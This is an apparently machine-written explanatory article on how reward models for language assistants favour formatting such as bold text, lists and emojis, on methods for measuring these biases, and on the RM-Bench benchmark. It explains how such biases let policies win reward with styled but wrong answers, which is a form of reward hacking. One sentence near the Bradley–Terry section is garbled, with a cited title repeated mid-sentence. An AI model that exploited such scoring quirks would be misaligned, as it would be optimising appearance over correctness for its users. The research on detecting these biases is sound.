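# Formatting, tone and stylistic preferences in language-model reward models

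## Reward models and how writing style enters their scores

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. Companies that build AI assistants use these scores in training. A language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score depends on the whole text, so bullet points, bold type, emojis, a confident tone or a stock phrase can change it, as can the answer's correctness. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) note in *Patterning in Practice* that length and formatting biases were present in the earliest reward models for language, persisted in later generations, and plausibly contribute to the recognizable tics of current assistants.

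### From preferences to a trained assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, a language model trained on a very large collection of documents to continue text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers so that it responds to requests. In many systems, the next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls an important tool for deploying the latest machine-learning systems. Developers use RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually tell which of two answers is better.

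Developers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and show them to a person, who picks one. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and a rejected answer. In some interfaces, the person also rates how strongly they prefer the chosen answer, on a scale of five or eight steps, but training usually uses only which answer they preferred. As Lambert points out, "chosen" is a relative label. It means that the person preferred that answer to the alternative, and both may be wrong.

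An LLM judge, a general language model instructed to compare or grade answers, can replace the human rater. Teams that cannot afford human data often use one. Outsiders do not know how the leading companies combine human and LLM judgments, though Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection".

Next the developers train a reward model to predict the choices. They usually take a language model, attach a small extra layer to its last internal state, and have that layer output a single number, the score r. Then they train the assistant itself, which in this role has the name "policy", to make the following quantity as large as possible:

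average score − β × (distance between the policy and the model it started from)

The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. It discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, which limits new stylistic habits but doesn't prevent them.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) note in *One Bias After Another* that reward models are also used for automated red-teaming (a machine search for inputs that make a model misbehave), filtering training data, and selecting the best of several answers. A quirk in the scores can affect any of these uses.

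### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 point gives 73%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. For each preference pair, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice:

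loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

With equal scores the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the average loss over all pairs small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats the procedure as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)

 defines it: logistic regression on score differences.

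Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that even adding a different amount for each prompt does not affect the fit. A score of 7 therefore has meaning only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

### Why the loss does not separate style from content

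A preference pair records which answer won and gives no reason. Suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer has better content and also has bold text, while the rejected answer has neither. Three reward models could divide their points between content and bold text in quite different ways and still fit these data equally well:

| Points for better content | Points for bold text | Training pairs: P(better, bold answer beats worse, plain one) | New pair: P(better, plain answer beats worse, bold one) |
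|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three have the same training loss because they differ only on pairs where the better answer is the plain one, and the training data contain no such pairs.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, proved a general version of this. They model the rater's choice as depending on a quality signal, which involves the prompt, and an "artifact" such as length or formatting, which does not. If the artifact rises in exact step with quality, weight can move from one to the other without changing any predicted probability, so one cannot tell from any amount of such data whether the raters cared about the artifact.

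Real data are less extreme. Wang and colleagues cite a range of 56–63% for how often the longer answer is chosen in open preference datasets, so the shorter answer won in many pairs. Because the correlations are imperfect, the effects can be separated in principle, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar warn that this takes a great deal of data when the correlations are strong.

If 80% of chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones, as in an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always picking the longer answer. A model that used only this cue would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer about 1.4 points higher. If 60% were longer, the best bonus would still be 0.4 points. The usual data also do little to train the model to use the prompt, because both answers are on topic. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that when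 "better" answers across a dataset tend to be detailed or polite, training may raise the weight of those features on all prompts, including those where they are irrelevant.

Testing accuracy on held-out pairs can miss a reward model's reliance on style, because pairs from the same source share the training data's correlations. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) introduced the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has low test error but leads to poor behavior once a policy optimizes it.

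### A small bonus, worked through

Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 points when an answer's key phrases are in bold. For two answers that differ only in this bolding, the predicted probability that a rater prefers the bold one is σ(0.5), or 62%. That preference looks mild, since 38 in 100 raters would still be expected to pick the plain version.

If better content raises the plain answer's score by 0.3 points, the bold answer's lead shrinks to 0.2 and the predicted preference for it falls to 55%, but it still ranks first. The plain answer ranks first only when its content advantage exceeds 0.5 points.

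The importance of the 55% depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, uses only the ranking. Given these two candidates, it always returns the bold one, even though the predicted preference for it is only 55%. Multiplying every score by ten would raise that preference to 88% without changing which answer best-of-n returns.

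Other methods change the policy itself:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) samples answers from the current policy and, in small steps, makes those that beat the expected score more likely.
- GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares each score with the group's mean, in units of the group's standard deviation.
- DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy on preference pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

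Developers can still use a reward model to produce the pairs for DPO. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled five answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. This pairing also depends only on the ranking, so an answer that scores slightly higher because of its bold text gets the same "chosen" label as one that scores much higher.

### Kinds of reward model

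A scalar reward model gives each answer one number. A pairwise model takes both answers together and outputs the probability that one is better. Liu and colleagues built theirs by having a language model output "A" or "B". A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict.

LLM judges also evaluate answers, guided only by a prompt. A well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, reproduced by Lambert, has an instruction to disregard length, but it includes "level of detail" among the merits to consider and has no instruction about lists or bold text. A judge's grade can serve directly as a reward. In one set-up in *Rethinking Reward Supervision* (2026), a fixed language model grades each answer from 1 to 10, and GRPO trains on the rescaled grade.

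Rubric graders check an answer against a list of criteria, often written for the particular prompt. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, express the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. *RubricBench* (2026) presents rubrics as a response to opaque scalar scores and to judges that invent critiques to justify a biased verdict. Style can still affect the score, because a grader may credit headings and lists under a criterion such as clarity.

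A policy trained with DPO also defines an implicit reward model. Its reward for an answer is β × log(π(answer) / π₀(answer)), where π is the probability under the trained policy and π₀ the probability under the model it started from. An answer scores high if training made it more likely. DPO uses this reward in the Bradley–Terry loss, so the reward has the same ambiguity between content and bold text.

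### Style preference and style bias

A style preference is a reward model's tendency to score answers higher or lower for their formatting, tone or wording. The 0.5 points for bold text are an example. Measuring such a preference doesn't require deciding whether bold text is good. A style bias is a style preference that does not follow answer quality, as judged by a stated standard such as human majority choice or correctness. Whether a preference counts as a bias can therefore depend on the standard used.

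Some of reward models' style preferences are sensible, and human raters share some of them. Numbered steps, for example, help in an installation guide. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the best level of conciseness differs between summaries and creative writing, so a reward model that favored one fixed level would misjudge at least one of them.

Under Zhang and colleagues' strict standard, when two answers differ only in a format feature, an unbiased model should pick the version with the feature about half the time. A model that always added 0.5 points for bold text would pick the bold version every time and fail badly. Fein and colleagues tie their standard to correctness instead. They require that length make no difference to the reward only when correctness is held fixed. For hedging, they want a direct correct answer to score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by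 a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong one. A penalty for hedging is therefore a bias only when the answer is wrong.

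## How a preference for style is measured

The worked example above assumed a bonus of 0.5 points for bold text. With a real reward model, researchers see only the scores and have to work out how much bold text contributed to them. Their methods differ mainly in how much else they hold fixed while the stylistic feature varies.

### Correlating a feature with scores or labels

The cheapest method needs no new text. A researcher takes existing answers, splits them by whether they have the feature, and compares the averages:

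naive estimate = average score with the feature − average score without it

For preference pairs, the equivalent is to check whether chosen answers have the feature more often than rejected ones. Either way, the result mixes the effect of the feature with the effects of whatever usually comes with it. Zhang and colleagues tabulated about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two models' answers. Exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of the preferred answers and 15.8% of the others. But the preferred answers also averaged 192 words, against 160 for the others, and a longer text has more places for an exclamation mark. The voters may have liked the punctuation, the length or the extra content.

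Length causes the most trouble because it correlates with many other features. Long answers have more room for lists and headings, and they are often more thorough. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people typically rate a thorough explanation with evidence above a brief, vague one, and that users sometimes ask for detail, so a correlation between length and preference is not necessarily an error. According to evidence collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), flattery and confident wording also tend to accompany length in preference data, and each carries some information about quality.

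Regression can separate some of these features by estimating the effect of each with the others held constant. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports a regression on human ratings in which a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and lists and headings with 1.93 more. But a regression can hold constant only measured features, and thoroughness is much harder to measure than the number of words or bullet points.

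Correlations are more informative when researchers look at a reward model's mistakes. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), an early study of length, tracked the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers during training. The gap stayed near zero for most pairs. Large gaps tended to favor the longer answer, including in the overwhelming majority of cases where the reward model confidently preferred the rejected answer. Thoroughness is a poor explanation for those cases, because human raters had rejected the longer answer. Lists or another feature that often accompanies length could still be responsible.

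### Deleting one pattern

A more controlled test changes the answer itself. Zhang and colleagues had seven open models answer Chatbot Arena prompts, picked answers containing a given pattern, such as bold text or an emoji, and removed only that pattern. They made 200 pairs per pattern and recorded how often a reward model scored the original higher, counting a tie as half a win. Removing bold type leaves the words unchanged, so neither version can be more thorough than the other.

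With 200 pairs, a reward model with no preference can easily pick the styled version anywhere from 43% to 57% of the time by chance. The reward model ArmoRM picked the version with emojis 55% of the time, which is within that range, but it picked the version with bold text 98% of the time, which is far outside it.

Deletion works well for patterns that can be removed without disturbing the rest of the text. It works less well for lists, where removing the markers can leave a run of fragments, and it doesn't work at all for vagueness or a confident tone, because there is no separate piece to remove. It also tests only answers that already have the pattern. Removing bold formatting from an answer written with it may not have the reverse of the effect of adding it to an answer written without it.

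### Rewriting, and why RATE does it twice

To test tone and wording, researchers try to make counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of an answer that differ in a single feature. They ask a language model to rewrite the answer with that feature changed, but language models tend to tidy a text as they rewrite it.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, describe a film review full of typos that a reward model scored at −7.6. They asked the language model GPT-4o to change only whether the review began with a vowel, but it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite therefore makes the first letter appear to be worth two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again so that it began with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

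Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), makes use of that second rewrite. For an answer without bold text it works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the answer to add bold text, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. The same model rewrites the result to take the bold text out again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites.
4. The researcher subtracts the score of the plain rewrite from the score of the bold one.

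The original answer's score plays no part. If Re(y, on) stands for a rewrite of answer y with the feature and Re(y, off) for one without it, the estimate for this answer is

effect = r(Re(y, on)) − r(Re(Re(y, on), off))

If an answer already has bold text, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The average score difference over all answers estimates the average treatment effect, which is the mean change in score from adding the feature while everything else stays the same. Researchers can also average separately over answers that started with the feature and answers that started without it. Reber and colleagues found that these two averages can differ substantially.

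Suppose a plain answer scores 2.0, a rewrite with bold text scores 2.9, and a second rewrite, back to plain text, scores 2.6. Comparing the bold rewrite with the original puts the effect of bold text at 0.9 points. RATE compares the two rewrites and puts the effect at 0.3, which leaves out the 0.6 points that came from tidying in both rewrites.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's unwanted changes follow the same pattern whether it adds or removes the feature. The second is that their effect on the score is simply added to the feature's effect, so that correcting typos changes the score by the same amount in a bold answer as in a plain one. Reber and colleagues proved that under these assumptions the estimate is correct on average, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers.

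Typo correction fits the first assumption well, since GPT-4o corrected typos almost every time. Length fits it badly, because a model has to add content to lengthen an answer and remove content to shorten one. The difference in content therefore depends on the direction of the rewrite and does not cancel, so RATE's estimate for length includes the value of whatever the rewriter added.

Reber and colleagues checked the method on cases where they knew roughly what the answer should be. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the other reviews clean. The first letter itself should have had no effect on the score. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became increasingly negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

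In another test, the researchers replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, whose score should depend little on length. They resampled about 9,000 reviews so that the share of positive reviews that were long rose in steps from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate of length's effect changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the RATE estimate stayed steady. The last test used 5,148 answers with human ratings for helpfulness. Helpfulness should have a real and constant effect on the score, but the naive estimate of that effect grew as the researchers strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity. Both rewriting methods gave nearly constant results, so the second rewrite added little.

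On real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. That is plausible for the average effect in the few open models they tested, but it doesn't explain the confident mistakes reported in *A Long Way to Go*. Reber and colleagues also tested a reward model meant to correct several biases in an earlier one, including length. By RATE's estimate, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalize complexity.

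### Skew rate and miscalibration rate

A treatment effect comes in reward points, and a point means different things in different reward models. Reber and colleagues dealt with this by standardizing the effects. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, count choices instead. They used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs in which one version has more of a feature, such as jargon, and then computed two rates:

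skew rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

miscalibration rate = (1/N) × Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|

N is the number of pairs, and Δsᵢ is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version. 1[Δsᵢ > 0] equals 1 if that difference is positive and 0 otherwise. The human choice hᵢ is 1 if most raters preferred the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature gets the higher score. The miscalibration rate is the share in which the reward model gives the higher score to a different version from the one most raters preferred.

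Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. They used these to calculate a human skew rate, which they treat as the target for a reward model. Zhang and colleagues always used a target of 50%. If people prefer the version with a list 80% of the time, a reward model with a skew rate of 50% meets Zhang and colleagues' target but is 30 points below Bharadwaj and colleagues' target.

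A matching skew rate is not enough, however. Take ten pairs that differ in bold text:

| | Human majority picks bold | Human majority picks plain |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward model picks bold** | 6 pairs | 2 pairs |
| **Reward model picks plain** | 2 pairs | 0 pairs |

The reward model and the human majority each pick the bold response in eight of the ten pairs, so both have a skew rate of 80%. But they disagree on four of the ten pairs, which makes the miscalibration rate 40%.

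When both skew rates are 80%, a miscalibration rate of 40% is the worst possible. A model that picked bold at random in 80% of cases would disagree with the majority only 32% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). If both skew rates were 50%, random choice would produce 50% disagreement, and a miscalibration rate of 40% would be better than chance. The miscalibration rate is therefore hard to interpret without both skew rates.

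Some of the disagreement also comes from having few raters. If 70% of people would prefer one version of an answer, a panel of three will pick the other version about 22% of the time. On pairs like that, a reward model that always matched the wider public would have a miscalibration rate of about 22%. With 100 pairs, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points.

Both rates ignore the size of the score difference, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3. That is appropriate for best-of-n, which uses only the ranking. For PPO, the average difference in points is also needed, because larger rewards change the policy more.

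### Searching for preferences that nobody has listed

All these methods require someone to name the feature first. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) use a language model to name the features instead. They count a feature as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version with the feature less than half the time. They tested Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

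The search runs separately on each of 20 prompt topics, such as Python debugging or workplace emails. Six open language models write answers and the reward model scores them. Another language model reads the ranked answers and proposes attributes that set the high-scoring ones apart. The researchers reverse the scores first, so this model looks for flaws in the answers that actually scored highest.

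A rewriter then adds each proposed attribute to sampled answers, and the reward model and the judge both compare the original and rewritten answers. The search keeps the attributes that best combine a high reward with a low rating from the judge. A language model writes four variations of each attribute kept, and the cycle repeats.

One line of candidates began with a single answer that contained a typo. Spelling errors lowered the reward by 0.40 points, and a variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra space between words, raised the reward by 0.91. This led to triple spaces between words, which raised it by 0.41, although the judge picked the triple-spaced version in only 3% of pairs.

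Wang and colleagues then tested the surviving candidates on prompts that the search had not used, with rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They corrected statistically for the number of candidates tested and removed duplicates and harmless attributes by hand, which left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics. On a further set of unseen prompts, with a stricter threshold, 10 of the 17 met both parts of the definition.

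The repeated rounds were compared with a flat search that proposes all its candidates at the start. Each version tested 320 candidates in total. Five rounds gave the best results, followed by three rounds and then the flat search. However, each version was run only once, and only six topics produced any candidates that survived validation, so the ranking is suggestive at best.

They also tested whether the proposal step would detect a planted bias, using three features: openings such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. When an answer had the feature, they added a fixed bonus to its reward and subtracted the same amount from the score that stood in for the judge's opinion. They also added random noise to both. The language model often identified the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus.

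Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that the model does not propose only features that separate high scores from low ones, so some of its successes may have come from guessing features that stand out anyway. The model did best when a moderate share of the answers had the feature, but with ten trials per setting the error bars were wide. All three planted features are familiar, so the test gives little idea of how often the search would miss something as odd as triple spacing, which it found only through mutation.

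*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model, the explainer, to read a prompt with a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer and describe behaviors that may explain the gap. A rewriter adds each behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A description passes only if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score. DPO then trains the explainer to favor descriptions that pass.

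For one reward model, 48% of the trained explainer's descriptions passed, compared with 36% of GPT-4o's. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass. More than half of the trained explainer's descriptions failed, so a plausible account of why one answer scored higher needs testing before anyone relies on it. The two-way test also partly protects against the effect of tidying, which tends to raise the score after both edits and so makes the removal half harder to pass.

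Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, have a language model write each candidate pattern, such as a certain number of list items, as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They run the code over a whole dataset and keep a pattern only if it is associated with the labels both in one part of the data and in a held-out part. For text classifiers, they also edit the pattern out and check whether the prediction changes. One pattern raised the odds of a label tenfold in the training data, but neither of the two classifiers they tested depended on it.

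They also ran only the statistical steps of the search on preference pairs from RewardBench 2, without testing a reward model. The length and formatting patterns they found describe the benchmark's labels and may or may not influence any particular reward model. Requiring code also limits the search to patterns a program can detect, which leaves out much of tone.

### Effects of the rewriter, the judge and the prompts

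Even the more controlled methods depend on a language model to change one thing at a time. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy usually compared a rewrite with the unedited answer, without RATE's second rewrite, so any tidying by the rewriter could still affect their estimates. As a check, they had GPT-5-mini, which was also one of the three rewriters, grade how well each edit left everything except the attribute unchanged. It gave full marks to 78–86% of the edits, depending on the rewriter. In one published example, the rewriter expanded a five-word refusal to endorse a conspiracy theory to 18 words by adding advice to see a mental health professional. A higher score for the longer version could reflect the advice or just the fuller reply.

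Using several rewriters exposes some of these problems. Triple spacing raised the reward by a reasonably consistent 1.27, 1.20 and 1.00 points with the three rewriters. For long, multi-sentence bullets in answers about TikTok ideas, the gains were 6.37, 0.27 and 0.99, and that candidate failed the final test. But if all three rewriters tidy text in the same way, their estimates will be wrong in the same way.

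Removing a feature cleanly seems to be harder than adding one. When He and colleagues simply asked a model to make the edits, a grader gave additions an average of 9.4 out of 10 and removals 8.0. When they also pointed the model to the exact phrases that showed the feature, the average for removals rose to 9.3.

LLM judges have their own style preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the more flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In Zhang and colleagues' deletion test, GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with the pattern 76–90% of the time for each of six patterns. These judges are all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figures may not apply to it, but the risk still does. If the reward model favors flattery, the search will discard flattery as a candidate when the judge prefers it too.

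A preference can also be missed when the judge is indifferent. One stock closing phrase raised Skywork-V2-8B's scores by about 0.9 points, but it did not count as a bias because its win rate with the judge was exactly 50%. Human votes avoid a judge's quirks but are expensive, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had only 100 pairs per feature.

The measured preference can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. On a broad mix of 512 prompts, putting an answer into list form changed Skywork-V2-8B's score by an average of 0.02 points. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it raised the score by 2.30. The effect of triple spacing ranged from +2.37 points on questions about conspiracy theories to −3.68 on requests for workplace emails. The average across all 20 topics was about +0.07, so a test that pooled them would have found almost no preference, even though the effect was large on many topics.

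Bharadwaj and colleagues chose prompts to suit each feature. They tested flattery on questions in which the user states an opinion, and vagueness on scientific questions, where a vague answer is plainly a flaw. This makes each problem easier to detect, but when vagueness has a higher miscalibration rate than flattery, part of the gap may come from the difference in questions.

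## Lists, bold text, headers and emojis

The deletion test by Zhang and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and published in 2025, covers six patterns and seven preference models. The table gives the results for five of the models, all built on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 or 3.1 models. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model picked the version with the pattern.

| Model | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
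|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |
| Pairwise-model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 |

All five models favored bold text, as did the sixth, GPT-4 Turbo, which picked the bold version 89.5% of the time. The only exception was Zephyr, a policy trained with DPO, whose implicit reward picked it 37.5% of the time. Preference for the sixth pattern, an affirmative opening such as "Sure", ranged from 21% for Zephyr to 88.75% for GPT-4 Turbo.

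Emojis divided the models much more sharply. FsfairX picked the version with emojis in 15% of pairs and Skywork-Critic in 97.25%. The two started from similar base models, so the base probably doesn't explain the difference. One possible reason is that Skywork-Critic compares two answers side by side, while FsfairX scores each answer alone. The three models that compare answers directly (Skywork-Critic, Pairwise-model and GPT-4 Turbo) all favored emojis, and none of the four that score answers separately showed a clear preference for them. But the seven models differ in many other ways, so this could be a coincidence.

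OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to reduce several biases, though not formatting ones. It had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger one for lists (84% against 68.5%).

Some of these preferences concern more than appearance. Deleting a link, unlike deleting bold markers, can remove a source that the reader might want, so it may be reasonable for a model to pick the linked version 64.5% of the time.

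Zhang and colleagues also looked for cases in which formatting reversed a choice. They asked GPT-4 to compare two correct calculations of the shadow that a 60-meter building casts when the sun is 22° above the horizon. GPT-4 first chose the answer with fuller mathematical notation. When the researchers added bold type to the other answer, GPT-4 chose that one instead and gave readability as the reason. In a second example, about the last word spoken at the end of the world, a numbered list with bold labels had the same effect. The published version of that formatted answer lacks a sentence from the original, so the edit changed more than the formatting.

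### A newer reward model, on two kinds of question

These percentages leave out the size of each preference. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy measured it in points when they revisited these patterns in 2026, using Skywork-V2-8B. They tested each feature on both a broad mix of prompts and requests for how-to guides. These are the average changes in score from having the feature, with 95% confidence intervals:

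| Feature | Broad mix | How-to guides |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
| Lists | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Links | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Exclamation marks | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Emojis | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

On the broad mix, the 0.39-point bonus for bold text corresponds to a 60% predicted preference for the bolded version under the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty for emojis is much larger, at 2.20 points, which corresponds to a 10% predicted preference for the version with emojis. The model rewards bold but penalizes italics, so it doesn't reward emphasis in general.

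The results roughly match those for FsfairX, which also favored bold text and disfavored emojis and exclamation marks. Links are an exception, since FsfairX mildly favored them. This difference may be partly due to method, because Zhang and colleagues deleted links that an answer already had, whereas a rewriter that adds a link has to supply an address and may invent it.

The gain of 2.30 points for lists on how-to questions corresponds to a 91% predicted preference for the response with a list. If how-to questions made up a tenth of the broad mix and lists had the same effect on them there, lists would have to lose an average of about 0.23 points on the other questions to produce the overall average of 0.02. The near-zero average could therefore include a mild penalty for lists on most questions.

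The reward model must be using the prompt in some way, because a fixed bonus for lists would have produced the same gain on both sets. That is partly reassuring, since numbered steps suit a how-to guide, but 2.30 points may still be too much. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy did not report human judgments on these edits, so their figures establish a style preference but not whether it is a bias.

Bold text, links and emojis also scored better on how-to questions than on the broad mix, by 0.65 to 0.74 points. None changed from a clear gain to a clear loss, so the kind of question mainly affected the size of the preference for these features.

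Bharadwaj and colleagues collected human judgments. They took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and made pairs of answers in which one had more structure. For a question about the benefits of exercise, for example, one answer listed better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood in a sentence, and the other numbered them. The models picked the structured answer 89.5% of the time. Among these models, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15% of the pairs, the lowest rate of the five features tested, so people shared much of the preference.

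The 89.5% skew rate seems hard to reconcile with the 0.02 points for lists on the broad mix. One possible reason is that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested older reward models, trained on an earlier Skywork collection. Lists may also suit short factual questions better than a broad mix of requests. Nobody has run both reward models on both sets of prompts, so the cause of the difference remains unclear.

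Headers have had less direct testing. Neither Zhang and colleagues' test of six patterns nor the 2026 retest included them. Ravuru and Srivastava's search found formatting patterns in RewardBench 2, but these describe the benchmark's labels rather than a reward model's scores.

### RM-Bench

A preference for formatting does the most obvious damage when it makes a reward model score a wrong answer above a correct one. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests for this with 1,327 prompts, each paired with a correct and an incorrect answer. Of these prompts, 529 are in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in coding and 129 in general chat.

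Earlier benchmarks often paired a better answer from a strong language model with a worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the strong model's style. For most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers. For chat, the researchers induced it to insert factual errors into its own good answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and coding, they sampled it repeatedly and used answer keys or automated tests to find one correct and one incorrect solution. For safety, the correct response refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one that sounds alarming. An uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful replies.

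GPT-4o's answers were usually long and formatted in Markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had GPT-4o make a long plain version of each answer by removing the Markdown, and then a short version by summarizing the plain one. Three versions of each answer give nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: long, plain | Wrong: long, formatted |
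|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct: long, plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: long, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

On Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and on Hard ones the wrong answer does. A reward model that ignored correctness and always favored the more elaborate style would score 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. On Normal, where the styles match, it would score about 50%, the same as guessing.

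A reward model that detects errors can still score 0% on Hard. Suppose it gives 0.3 points for correctness and 0.5 points for each step up in style. It gets every Normal comparison right, but on Hard the wrong answer wins by 0.2 points when it is one style step higher and by 0.7 when it is two. Comparing the Normal and Hard scores therefore shows whether a reward model fails to detect errors or detects them but gives style more weight.

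The Hard group mixes the effects of formatting and length, because the more elaborate answer is usually longer. In chat, short correct answers average 40 tokens (words or pieces of words), long plain wrong answers 406, and formatted wrong answers 489. Long plain correct answers, which are also compared with the formatted wrong ones, average 351. A low Hard score may therefore reflect a preference for longer answers, which some reward models have, though others prefer shorter ones.

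### A formatted wrong answer that wins

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, give an example in which the prompt asks why leaves change color in autumn. A short, plain answer correctly explains that plants stop producing chlorophyll as daylight decreases, which makes other pigments visible. Another answer opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs and puts key phrases in bold, but it falsely claims that trees release an "autumn hormone" that turns the leaves red and purple.

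FsfairX scores the formatted wrong answer at −3.0312 and the plain correct answer at −3.0468. The difference of about 0.0156 points implies a predicted preference of only 50.4% for the wrong answer, but best-of-n sampling would still select it.

The lead is 1/64, the distance between neighboring numbers of this size in bfloat16, a compact number format common in language models. If FsfairX produced its scores in that format, the lead is about as small as it could be, and a slight change in rounding could have made the scores equal. The formatted answer won despite a false claim, but the example doesn't show a strong preference for formatting. The answer was also longer, so its win can't be attributed to the bold text alone. The exclamation mark probably didn't help, since FsfairX usually favored answers without them in Zhang and colleagues' test.

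A reward model can penalize a factual error less than it rewards a stylistic addition. In an example from Liu, Yao and colleagues, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to a one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead. Replacing the correct term "superposition" with the wrong term "entanglement" lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version then raised its score by 0.19, putting it above the correct version.

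### From below chance to above 90%

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. Of the 20 with the best overall scores, 13 scored below 50% on Hard, which is worse than random guessing. The top model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 46.6% on Hard, with 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in coding.

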